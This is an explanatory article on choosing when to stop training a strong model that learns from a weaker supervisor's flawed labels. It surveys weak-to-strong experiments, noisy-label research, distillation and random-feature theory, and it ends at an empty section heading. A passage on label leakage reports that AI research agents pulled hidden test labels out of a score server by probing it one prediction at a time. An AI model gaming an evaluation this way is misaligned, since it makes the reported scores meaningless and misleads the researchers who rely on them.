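# Early stopping without true labels when a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

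## The setting: weak labels, a strong student and the choice of when to stop

Early stopping means ending a machine learning model's training before the model fits its training data as closely as it can, or going back to a copy saved before that point. Trainers do this because performance on new examples often improves for a while and then declines. To detect the decline, they normally need examples with correct answers that the model has not trained on.

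In weak-to-strong training, the trainer has no true labels. A strong model learns from a less capable model's labels, some of which are wrong, and its real accuracy can peak before training ends. The trainer has to use the flawed labels and the strong model's behaviour to decide when to stop.

Interest in this problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of today's training relies on people judging a model's outputs, which gets difficult once the model does things its judges cannot check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed simulating that situation by having a small model supervise a large one. The small model represents the human supervisors, and the large one represents a future model more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the two models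 the same roles. One weakness of the analogy matters for stopping. As Burns and colleagues point out, a future model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may imitate human mistakes much more easily than their large models imitated the mistakes of small ones.

### The experiment, step by step

Both models start out pretrained, which for a language model means it has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.

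1. Researchers fine-tune the small model on true labels, that is, on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels examples it has not trained on. Its predictions are the weak labels. Fresh examples matter here because on its own training data the supervisor could simply repeat answers it had memorized.
3. Researchers fine-tune the large model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
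4. They score the student on a test set with true labels, which neither model has trained on.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. They kept questions that shared a passage in the same half so that the supervisor would not label near-copies of its training examples. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and their tasks were chess puzzles, comparisons between chatbot answers, and 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions. Later experiments use models that anyone can download. The research group EleutherAI used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues behind Anthropic's 2026 article, paired Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with Qwen3-4B-Base.

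Weak labels can be soft or hard. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.8 that an answer is correct, the soft label is 0.8 and the hard label is "correct", which leaves out the supervisor's uncertainty. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and the chatbot comparisons, but for chess they used the supervisor's single most likely move.

One more training run supplies a reference point. Researchers fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, and the accuracy it reaches is the strong ceiling. The standard score compares the student with its supervisor and with this ceiling:

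PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student as good as one trained on true labels. EleutherAI's researchers note that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws, would also score 0. A student can therefore learn to match its supervisor's labels too closely.

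PGR depends on the performance metric and the baseline used to compute it. EleutherAI's team used ROC AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) instead of accuracy, so its values are not exactly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. PGR usually measures recovery from the supervisor's performance, but *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures recovery from the untrained student's, which can give a very different result. In one of its multiple-choice experiments, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained 13-billion-parameter student 73.8%, the same student after training on unfiltered weak labels 74.7%, and the student trained on true labels 81.2%. The usual formula gives a PGR of 0.83, but the recovery measured from the untrained student is 0.12, because the student had nearly all of its lead over the supervisor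 before training began.

### Ordinary early stopping

Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a guide written when neural networks were small, describes the basic method. The trainer holds back part of the labelled data as a validation set and trains on the rest. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), the trainer measures the error on the validation set. Training stops as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and the trainer keeps the network from that previous check.

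Real error curves are too bumpy for this simple recipe. One of Prechelt's curves, from a network trained on a glass dataset, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best point is epoch 205, and the recipe would have stopped training long before then. One remedy is to wait until the error has risen at several checks in a row. Current software has a similar setting called patience, which R Documentation's *callback_early_stopping* defines as the number of epochs without improvement after which training stops.

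Deciding when to end training is separate from deciding which checkpoint, or saved copy of the student, to keep. With a patience of five epochs, training stops after five epochs without improvement, so the last checkpoint is five epochs past the best one seen. Keras, a software library for training neural networks, can restore the best epoch's weights, but by default it keeps the last ones.

Early stopping assumes that error on the validation set resembles error in real use. That is reasonable when the validation labels are correct, but in the weak-to-strong setting the held-out labels come from the same supervisor as the training labels and contain the same sort of mistakes. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used accuracy against held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. They did not stop early on the other tasks, and trained for five epochs on chess and one epoch on the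 chatbot comparisons. EleutherAI's team also used weak validation labels for stopping, so it had four separate data sets: true labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, weak labels to decide when to stop, and true labels for the final score.

### The stopping problem

Suppose a training run saves checkpoints 1 to T, and let a(t) be the accuracy of checkpoint t on true labels. A label-free stopping rule chooses one of these checkpoints without access to a(t). It uses the inputs, the weak labels and the student's outputs at each checkpoint. Some rules also use gradients, the directions in which training pushes the model's weights.

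It makes sense to let checkpoint 1 be the student before any training on weak labels, because that student can already be good, as the results in *Trust Functions* show. In some of the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, it beat the same student trained on a much weaker supervisor's labels.

Oracle stopping picks the checkpoint with the highest a(t). Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because it uses the true labels that are supposed to be missing, and they use it only for comparison. Because test scores are noisy, the highest of many tends to overstate the best accuracy slightly.

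Stopping regret is the oracle's accuracy minus the accuracy of the checkpoint selected by the rule, or the same difference measured in PGR. If the supervisor has 70% accuracy and the strong ceiling is 90%, the gap is 20 points.

| Checkpoint | True accuracy | PGR | Regret (PGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's choice | 84% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Rule's choice | 81% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Last checkpoint | 79% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

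The rule's regret is 3 points of accuracy, or 0.15 in PGR. Without a stopping rule, a trainer would have kept the last checkpoint. Perfect stopping would have gained 5 points over that checkpoint, and the rule gained 2 of them, or 40%. It helps to know all of these figures, because the PGR and the percentage can each mislead alone. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were only 5 points, the same 3-point loss would be a regret of 0.60 in PGR. And when the last checkpoint is nearly as good as the best, small differences in accuracy can greatly change the percentage of available gain.

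A method that supposedly uses no true labels can still depend on them in several ways. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found one of these in the neighbouring field of weak supervision, where labels come from heuristic rules and similar cheap sources. Methods that seemed to need only weak labels relied on correctly labelled validation examples, partly to decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues used weakly labelled validation sets instead, on eight language datasets, the methods barely beat the weak labels themselves. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark in the same field, still uses clean validation labels for early stopping and discloses this.

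True labels can also leak in less obviously, through the score itself. Wen and colleagues had AI agents try to improve PGR, removed all true labels from the agents' workspace, and let them send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Since the agents could do this as often as they liked, the researchers concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set. Some agents even worked out individual true labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. For the same reason, a stopping rule is not label-free on a dataset if someone tuned its threshold using PGR on that dataset.

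### What the rule cannot see

The most obvious thing a rule can measure is weak-label agreement, the share of inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. On a task with two possible answers, agreement and accuracy have an exact relation. Call an error copied if the supervisor is wrong and the student gives the same wrong answer. Then, with everything as a share of the inputs:

student accuracy = agreement + (1 − supervisor accuracy) − 2 × copied errors

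The supervisor's accuracy is the same for every checkpoint, so the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints depends only on how often each agrees with the supervisor and how often each copies its errors. The stopping rule can measure only the agreement. In the example above, the best checkpoint might agree with the supervisor on 76% of inputs and copy its errors on 11%, which gives an accuracy of 76 + 30 − 22 = 84%. The last checkpoint might agree on 85% and copy errors on 18%, which gives 85 + 30 − 36 = 79%. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points even though agreement has risen by 9.

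More unlabelled data does not remove this difficulty. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a related problem, choosing which supervisors a linear student should learn from. They construct two worlds that have the same inputs, two supervisors and trained students, and differ only in the true answers. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Any procedure without true labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of the two worlds, about whether training helped. The same argument applies to checkpoints, although the theorem does not cover them. If two checkpoints disagree on some yes-or-no questions, either could be right about those questions, and the inputs, weak labels and outputs would be identical in both cases.

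So every label-free rule rests on an assumption about what the supervisor's mistakes are like.

### Two kinds of error

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors that illustrate the main distinction. They started from true labels and flipped just enough to match the accuracy of a real weak model, choosing the longest prompts in one version and random prompts in another.

The first version is a case of systematic error, a mistake that one can predict from the input. Length is visible in every prompt, so the student can learn the pattern "if the question is very long, give the opposite answer". It will then apply this pattern to long questions it has never seen, which lowers its test accuracy.

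The random flips are example-specific errors. Nothing in a science question predicts whether its label was flipped, so the student can reproduce a flipped label only by memorizing that question, which doesn't help with the next one. A rule that looks for signs of memorization may therefore detect a student fitting random flips, but a student learning the length pattern shows few such signs.

A simpler experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much this matters when label accuracy is held equal. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, and it improved little on the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, flipping enough of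 them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

Theoretical work makes a similar distinction. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) splits the error of both supervisor and student into a part from label noise and a part from spurious correlations, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For flipped labels, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, a student stopped at the right time fits all the correctly labelled training examples and none of the flipped ones.

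Real supervisors make both kinds of mistake, and the same mistake can be either kind, depending partly on the student. Suppose a supervisor mislabels sarcastic film reviews as positive. A student that cannot recognize sarcasm could only memorize those labels one by one, while a more capable student could learn to label sarcastic reviews as positive and repeat the error on every new one.

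## How true accuracy rises and falls during training

The best-known curves of a student's true accuracy come from the chatbot comparisons that Burns and colleagues ran in 2023. The students were reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, ideally giving higher scores to the replies people prefer. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot.

### The reward-model curves

Each training example is a conversation with two possible replies. The supervisor scores both, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the second reply is better. This probability is the soft weak label. The student scores the same two replies and learns to match this probability.

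During the single epoch of training, Burns and colleagues repeatedly tested each student against human labellers' preferences, which serve as the true labels here.

How true accuracy changed during training depended on how much bigger the student was than its supervisor. When the size difference was small, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When it was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended. Oracle stopping typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR, which is a lot for this task because students trained to the end usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Even a perfectly timed stop would have left most of the performance gap unrecovered, so overfitting to the supervisor was only part of the problem. Accuracy also rose and then fell on the language tasks, where oracle stopping produced larger gains.

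### Overfitting without repetition

In ordinary overfitting, a network trains on the same examples repeatedly and lowers its training error by memorizing details of them that don't help with new examples.

That cannot explain a decline within the first epoch. Each comparison comes up only once during an epoch, although some text may recur because one conversation can supply several comparisons. The student can therefore lower its loss only by getting better at predicting which reply the supervisor would prefer in comparisons it hasn't seen. For example, if the supervisor tends to prefer longer replies even when they are worse, a student that picks up this tendency will do better on its training objective and worse at the real task.

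So the student generalizes well, but it partly generalizes the supervisor's bad judgement. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. On this view, any lead the student has over the supervisor is temporary, and it lasts in practice because training data and time are limited.

In the earlier example of a student whose accuracy falls from 84% to 79%, closer imitation raises the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers from 65% to 67% of inputs. This adds 2 points to the student's accuracy, but the additional copied errors subtract 7. Agreement with correct answers cannot exceed the supervisor's accuracy, here 70%, so a student that already agrees with nearly all the correct answers has little to gain from closer imitation, but can still copy many more errors.

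### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors on test questions. Agreement was high for all tasks and model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which shows that the students shared some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that shares none of its mistakes can agree with it on at most 70%. If they agree on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of questions.

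Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because the larger students had more capacity to imitate and were trained without early stopping. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. In another experiment, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

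Overfitting is worst when the gap between student and supervisor is large, yet large students copy the fewest errors. Both can be true because the accuracy curves compare a student with itself at an earlier time, whereas the agreement analysis compares different students at the end of training. The student in the example above overfits, going from 11 points of copied errors to 18, but it could still end with fewer than a much smaller student, which might share 22 points of the supervisor's errors from early on and never decline in accuracy.

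A large student also has more to lose, because it may know the answers to many questions that its supervisor gets wrong. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has evidence that this lead depends on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) took copies of two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, from successive stages of their pretraining and fine-tuned each copy on weak labels. The copies from early stages failed to benefit. With more pretraining, the accuracy after fine-tuning rose quickly and then levelled off. (These curves run over pretraining, so they do not show when to stop fine-tuning.)

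The supervisor's accuracy also matters. For a given student, a larger gap between student and supervisor means the supervisor is less accurate, so the student learns from more wrong labels.

A student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without having imitated it. A small student would probably get many of the same hard questions wrong even after training on true labels. Small students' extra agreement with the supervisor may come partly from this, but agreement rates alone cannot show how much.

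### What noisy-label research found earlier

The idea that networks learn correct patterns before they fit wrong labels predates weak-to-strong training and comes from experiments on image classifiers with deliberately corrupted labels.

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels. A network trained with such labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new pictures. Such networks therefore have enough capacity to memorize every wrong label they get, so if they learn anything useful from partly wrong labels, limited capacity is not the reason.

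In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomized some of the training labels and measured accuracy on correctly labelled validation images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorize the exceptions afterwards.

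In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly corrupted, and tracked the mislabelled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images. Later, it predicted the wrong labels instead. They called these phases early learning and memorization.

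These networks started from random weights and trained for many epochs on labels whose errors followed no pattern. A strong student starts out pretrained and usually trains for only a few epochs, and many of its supervisor's errors do follow a pattern. The student should probably still learn a pattern that most labels support before it learns the exceptions. But in the image experiments, the exceptions were isolated wrong labels that the networks had to memorize. A student can learn a systematic error without memorizing individual labels, and it can do so early if the error's pattern is simple enough.

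Burns and colleagues showed how much this changes the course of training by using artificial supervisors. On three language datasets, they tracked how often the student agreed with the supervisor under several kinds of error.

- With a real weak model's errors, there was often a period of generalization, and then a period in which the student learned the errors.
- With wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student overfitted much faster.
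- With randomly flipped labels, the student often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors.

The last result complicates borrowing a stopping rule from noisy-label research. The classic case in that field is random label errors, which produce the peak in true accuracy that a stopping rule should find. In these fine-tuning runs, the supervisor's own errors produced a peak, but random errors often did not, presumably because the student did not train long enough to memorize them.

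### Curves from newer experiments

Most later work on weak-to-strong training reports accuracy only at the end of training. One exception is *From Linear to Nonlinear*, whose experiments use small networks and artificial data. Each input contains two signals that indicate the class and one patch of noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard, and the supervisor, a linear network, cannot use the hard ones. On the 30% of inputs that have only hard signals, it does no better than guessing. The supervisor's test accuracy is 85.1%, about what one would expect if it got half of those inputs wrong and nearly all the others right.

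The student is a nonlinear network that can in principle solve the whole task. Its true accuracy during training followed one of three curve shapes, depending on the number of weak labels.

| Weak labels | Course of true accuracy | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Stays close to the supervisor's accuracy while the student fits every training label | Little to gain |
| 2,000 | Rises more slowly than training accuracy and ends above the supervisor's | Harmful if it comes too soon |
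| 20,000 | Rises faster than training accuracy, becomes nearly perfect, then falls | Large gain |

With 20,000 labels, the student was nearly perfect on new inputs when it matched only about as many of its training labels as the supervisor had got right, which is consistent with the paper's theorem. Its accuracy later declined, which the theorem does not cover. The run lasted 10,000 epochs, so this student, unlike the reward models, had plenty of opportunity to memorize.

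The same paper also reports an experiment on handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to make them hard to read. The researchers trained every student for 300 epochs and compared final accuracies. With 500 weak labels, the student ended 1.4 points below its supervisor. With 1,000 it ended 2.4 points ahead, but with 2,500 the lead was only 0.7 points. The results varied a lot between repeated runs, so they only suggest that adding labels beyond some point can lower the student's accuracy at the end of training, but this fits the results on the artificial data.

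For pretrained language models, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) increased the number of epochs so that students would imitate their supervisors more closely. The accuracy of Pythia students with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters fell towards the supervisor's level. Their calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, also fell, so a student's confidence can become more reliable while its accuracy drops.

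GPT-2-XL, another student, fell below the 90.95% accuracy of GPT-2-Base, the smallest model in its family. Perfect imitation would only bring a student down to its supervisor's accuracy, so a student that drops further must be making mistakes of its own. This suggests that repeated epochs also caused ordinary overfitting.

Researchers sometimes infer overfitting from final scores alone. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Plain training on the weak labels gave a PGR of 7%. Training only on questions that the supervisor answered consistently enough across ten attempts raised it to 99%. The wrong labels evidently did a lot of damage, but we can't tell from final scores when it happened. The student may have been more accurate halfway through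 training than at the end, or it may have learned the errors from the start. Early stopping would help only in the first case.

### More labels from the same teacher

Larger-scale evidence comes from distillation, in which one language model (the teacher) provides the training targets for another (the student). Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from scratch to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using only the teacher's probabilities as targets. Some students were larger than their teachers, which makes the setting similar to weak-to-strong training, except that these students had no pretraining.

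Busbridge and colleagues varied the amount of distillation data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and measured how well each student predicted real text. Students larger than their teacher could beat it, but only with a limited amount of data. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. The researchers explain that a larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, and will learn that function if it sees the teacher's outputs on enough inputs. They say this does not explain why the student was ahead earlier.

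This closely matches what Burns and colleagues predicted about unlimited data. It compares students that received different amounts of data, rather than following one student through training, but when a model sees each example only once, more data and longer training are nearly the same thing.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, interpret the result as a case where too many teacher labels erased the student's lead over the teacher. They prove that a similar loss can occur in linear regression even if every student trains until it fits its labels completely. Limiting the number of weak labels can therefore provide some of the benefit of early stopping.

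Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a mixture of real text and a teacher's predictions. Giving the teacher more weight made the training loss fall faster at first, whether the teacher was strong or weak, but with a weak teacher, a heavy weight led to a higher final loss. One weak teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and had trained on as much text as the student would. With 20% of the weight on this teacher, the student predicted text from unfamiliar sources 1.6% better than a student trained on real text alone, but with all of the weight on the teacher, it did 28.5% worse. The training curves converged steadily, so there was no peak at which to stop, but an early comparison would still have favoured putting too much weight on the teacher.

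One distillation experiment seems to conflict with the reward-model experiment, in which accuracy fell even though every comparison was new. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used one language model as the ground truth, trained a teacher to imitate it, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. They could then measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the ground truth. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's responses, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved away from the ground truth. It did not move away when the researchers generated new responses during training.

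The likely reason is the student's accuracy relative to its teacher's. Distillation normally uses a teacher that is larger and better than the student, so imitating it more closely on new inputs also brings the student closer to the truth. Tiapkin and colleagues mention the opposite case, a student that starts out closer to the truth than its teacher, as a simple example of how the harmful drift could arise. A strong student with a weak supervisor is often in that position, at the start or soon after. Fresh data can keep the student from memorizing individual labels, but it also teaches the student more about its supervisor's errors.

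## Why the true signal is often learned first

A student learns the true task and its supervisor's errors from the same weak labels, so accuracy can peak early only if the student learns the task faster than the errors. In models simple enough to solve exactly, this happens because the student learns different parts of the supervisor's function at different speeds.

These models predict a number rather than a class. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, averaged over inputs. The true loss is the same average with the correct values in place of the supervisor's predictions.

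### How fast the student learns each component

A function can be a sum of simpler components, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Suppose the supervisor's function has coefficient b on some component, and the student's coefficient on the same component, c, starts at zero. The student trains by gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of fresh supervisor-labeled inputs.

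If training changes only how the student weights a fixed set of features, there is a set of components that it learns independently of one another. Each coefficient follows the same equation:

rate of change of c = λ × (b − c)

The solution is:

c(t) = b × (1 − exp(−λt))

The number λ is the component's eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the student's features express that component. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, each component is one input and its eigenvalue is that input's variance. An input that varies a lot has a large effect on the predictions, so training corrects its coefficient quickly.

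The student has learned 63% of a coefficient with eigenvalue λ by time 1/λ and 95% by time 3/λ. A coefficient whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to reach the same percentage.

Given enough time, the student learns all of the supervisor's coefficients, including the wrong ones. But if the true signal lies in components with large eigenvalues and the errors lie in components with small ones, the student learns nearly all of the true signal before it learns much of the error.

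### An example with two components

Suppose the true function is component 1 with a coefficient of 1. The supervisor has this right, but adds an error of 0.3 on component 2. Its true loss is therefore 0.3² = 0.09. The student's eigenvalues are 1 for component 1 and 0.01 for component 2, so its true loss at time t is:

exp(−2t) + 0.09 × (1 − exp(−0.01t))²

The left-hand term is the part of the truth the student hasn't learned yet, and the right-hand term is the error it has copied.

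| Time | Truth not yet learned | Error copied | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.00001 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00021 | 0.00026 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

The true loss is lowest near t = 5, at about 0.00026, which is roughly 350 times smaller than the supervisor's. It then rises back towards 0.09, even though the student's loss on the weak labels keeps falling.

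Stopping too late is safer here than stopping too early. At time 1, a fifth of the best stopping time, the student is still worse than its supervisor. At time 100, 20 times the best stopping time, it keeps about 60% of its best possible gain over the supervisor.

Early stopping doesn't help if the eigenvalues are reversed, with the truth in the slow component and the error in the fast one. The student then copies the error almost at once, and its loss never drops below the supervisor's.

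This may explain what Burns and colleagues saw with their artificial supervisors. A rule such as "give the wrong answer to long questions" is simple, so it probably belongs to a fast component, and their student learned it quickly. Random flips follow no pattern, so they would be spread thinly over very many slow components, which fits with the student often not learning them at all.

Training on more data has an effect similar to training for longer. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a linear regression in which the number of components a model can learn from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1/α), where α describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. If α is 2, a model with a hundred times as much data can learn ten times as many components. With a weak supervisor, some of the additional components may contain mostly errors.

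### Networks with random features

The example assumed that the supervisor's errors lie in a slow component. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in a particular kind of network.

The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks. The bottom layer's weights are random and fixed, so each unit computes a random feature of the input. Training adjusts only how the top layer combines these features. The student has many more units than the supervisor (infinitely many in the proofs). Neither network is pretrained. The supervisor trains on true values until it is as accurate as its features allow, so its only source of error is having too few units. The student starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs by gradient flow.

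In the linear version, suppose a few high-variance inputs determine the true value and many low-variance inputs are irrelevant. Each of the supervisor's random features mixes all the inputs, so a supervisor with only a few features cannot use the relevant inputs without also putting some weight on the irrelevant ones. These stray weights are errors in slow components. Medvedev and colleagues proved that they make up most of the error when the supervisor has many units.

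A student that stops at the right time has copied the weights on the relevant inputs and has barely started on the others. For a suitable choice of input variances, the student's error is at most about the square of the supervisor's, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of relevant inputs. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, its square is 0.0001. (All errors here are relative to a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1.)

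In that result, both errors shrink towards zero as the networks grow. In another of their theorems, the supervisor's error does not vanish, and the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the supervisor's error. This guarantees an improvement only if the supervisor's error is below 0.01.

Medvedev and colleagues also studied networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The inputs lie on a sphere, and the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of waves. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly and have smaller eigenvalues. If the true function is an even polynomial of fixed degree, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's goes to zero as the supervisor gets wider, so PGR, computed from losses, approaches 1.

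PGR does not show how small the student's error gets, so they also derived a bound on it in terms of the supervisor's error. In more than 200 dimensions, the student's error is at most of the order of the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, again up to logarithmic factors. This exponent depends on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the expected error would be the same if the components' values on random inputs were Gaussian random numbers. Experiments in several settings support the assumption, but nobody has proved it for these networks.

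The researchers also ran simulations. In one, the inputs had 32 dimensions, the supervisors had between 16 and 256 ReLU units and the student had 16,384. With a well-chosen stopping time, the student did much better than its supervisor, and the advantage grew with the supervisor's width. When training continued to convergence, the advantage disappeared. The fitted exponent was above 1.49 for the ReLU networks and very close to 2 for the linear ones. But the researchers fitted these exponents to the lowest true loss on each curve, which is oracle stopping, so the simulations don't show that anyone could find those stopping times without true values.

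### How much a perfect stop can gain

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that if the supervisor's error is E, the student's error is at least ¾E², whatever the stopping time. This limit also holds for other student features, including pretrained ones, and for many other ways of restraining the student. A supervisor that has learned very little therefore cannot produce an excellent student. When the supervisor's error is 0.9, a more exact version of the bound puts the student's error at 0.65 or higher. In a chain of students, each trained on the one before, every student still has an error of at least ¼E².

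In the two-component example, the student's error of 0.00026 is well below the limit of ¾ × 0.09², or about 0.006. This is possible because the supervisor was not optimally trained. Multiplying its outputs by 0.92 would have reduced its error from 0.09 to 0.083, and optimal training would already have made any such correction.

An optimally trained supervisor with too few features underestimates the true function. If the true function has size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is E, the supervisor's coefficient on the true function is 1 − E. This shortfall contributes E² to the squared error, and the remaining E − E² comes from components unrelated to the true function. Stopping early can keep the student from learning the unrelated components, but it can't correct the shortfall, because the student trains only on labels in which the true function is scaled by 1 − E.

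For a supervisor with an error of 0.09, the coefficient on the truth is 0.91. The coefficient's shortfall from 1 accounts for 0.0081 of the error, and the unrelated components account for 0.0819. With these numbers in the two-component example, the student reaches its lowest loss, about 0.0086, a little after t = 7. This is about a tenth of the supervisor's loss, a much smaller improvement than the 350-fold one in the original example.

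### A formula for the stopping time

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied the same kind of supervisor and student and derived formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. They split the error into two parts:

- The squared bias is the error that would remain after averaging the students of many supervisors, each with its own random features. It falls during training, as the students learn the truth.
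- The variance measures how much a student's predictions depend on which random features its supervisor happened to have. It rises during training, as the student copies its supervisor's particular errors.

The error is all bias at the start, and by the end bias and variance add up to the supervisor's error. If variance is the larger part by then, the two cross somewhere in between, and Oliveira and Paquette put the best stopping time at the crossing. The sum is actually lowest where bias falls as fast as variance rises, but the error at the crossing is never more than twice the minimum. In the earlier example, the two terms cross at about t = 4.4, where the loss is 0.00033, compared with a minimum of 0.00026.

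For ReLU networks and a true function made of harmonics of a single degree, they give an explicit stopping time:

T = [log(supervisor's width) + log(1 / supervisor's error)] / eigenvalue of the true component

At this stopping time, the student's error is of the order of the supervisor's error squared. This exponent of 2 improves on the earlier 1.49, and no stopping time can achieve a higher one. The result also assumes Gaussian universality and that the formulas accurately describe the actual networks. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, the formulas closely matched the networks.

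The formulas also show what happens at other stopping times. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, the true function has degree 2 and the supervisor has d⁵ units, which gives it an error of about d⁻³. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the student's error is then as follows. (There is no row for degree 3 or 5 because ReLU features do not express odd degrees above 1.)

| Highest degree learned when training stops | Stopping time | Student's error |
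|---|---|---|
| 1 | d² | Stays close to 1 |
| 2 | d³ | d⁻⁶, the square of the supervisor's |
| 4 | d⁵ | d⁻⁵ |
| 6 | d⁷ | d⁻³, the same as the supervisor's |

With many dimensions, the times in the rows are very far apart. A trainer can therefore overshoot the best stopping time by a large factor and still get a student much better than the supervisor. But stopping before the student has learned the true component leaves it far worse than the supervisor.

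### What a trainer would need to know

A trainer could compute some terms in the formula for this stopping time without true labels, because the supervisor's width is known and the eigenvalues depend only on the inputs and the student's features. But the formula also requires the supervisor's error and the degree of the true function, which both depend on true values.

Not knowing the supervisor's error is the smaller problem, because the error appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 dimensions, a supervisor of 100³ units and an error of 0.01, the two logarithms add up to about 18.4. If the trainer misestimates the error by a factor of ten, the sum changes by 2.3, about an eighth.

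A mistake about the degree has a much larger effect. In d dimensions, eigenvalues shrink roughly as d^−(k+1) for degree k, so with 100 dimensions the student takes about 10,000 times as long to learn a function of degree 4 as one of degree 2. In the small example, if the eigenvalue of the true component were 0.1 instead of 1, the best stopping time would move from 5 to about 32. Stopping at 5 would then leave a loss of 0.37, four times the supervisor's.

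A trainer could try to estimate the degree from the weak labels by measuring the supervisor's coefficient on each component and guessing that the large ones are real and the small ones are errors. In these random-feature networks that would often be a good guess, because a wide supervisor's errors are small and spread over many components.

But it is still an assumption about the supervisor. In the two-component example, the trainer would see coefficients of 1 and 0.3. If the 0.3 is an error, the best time to stop is 5. If the 0.3 is part of the truth, the supervisor is perfect and the student should never stop. Stopping at 5 would then leave a loss of about 0.08. The inputs, the weak labels and the student's whole training run are identical in both cases, so no rule can distinguish them without true labels.

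### When different parts of the truth need different times

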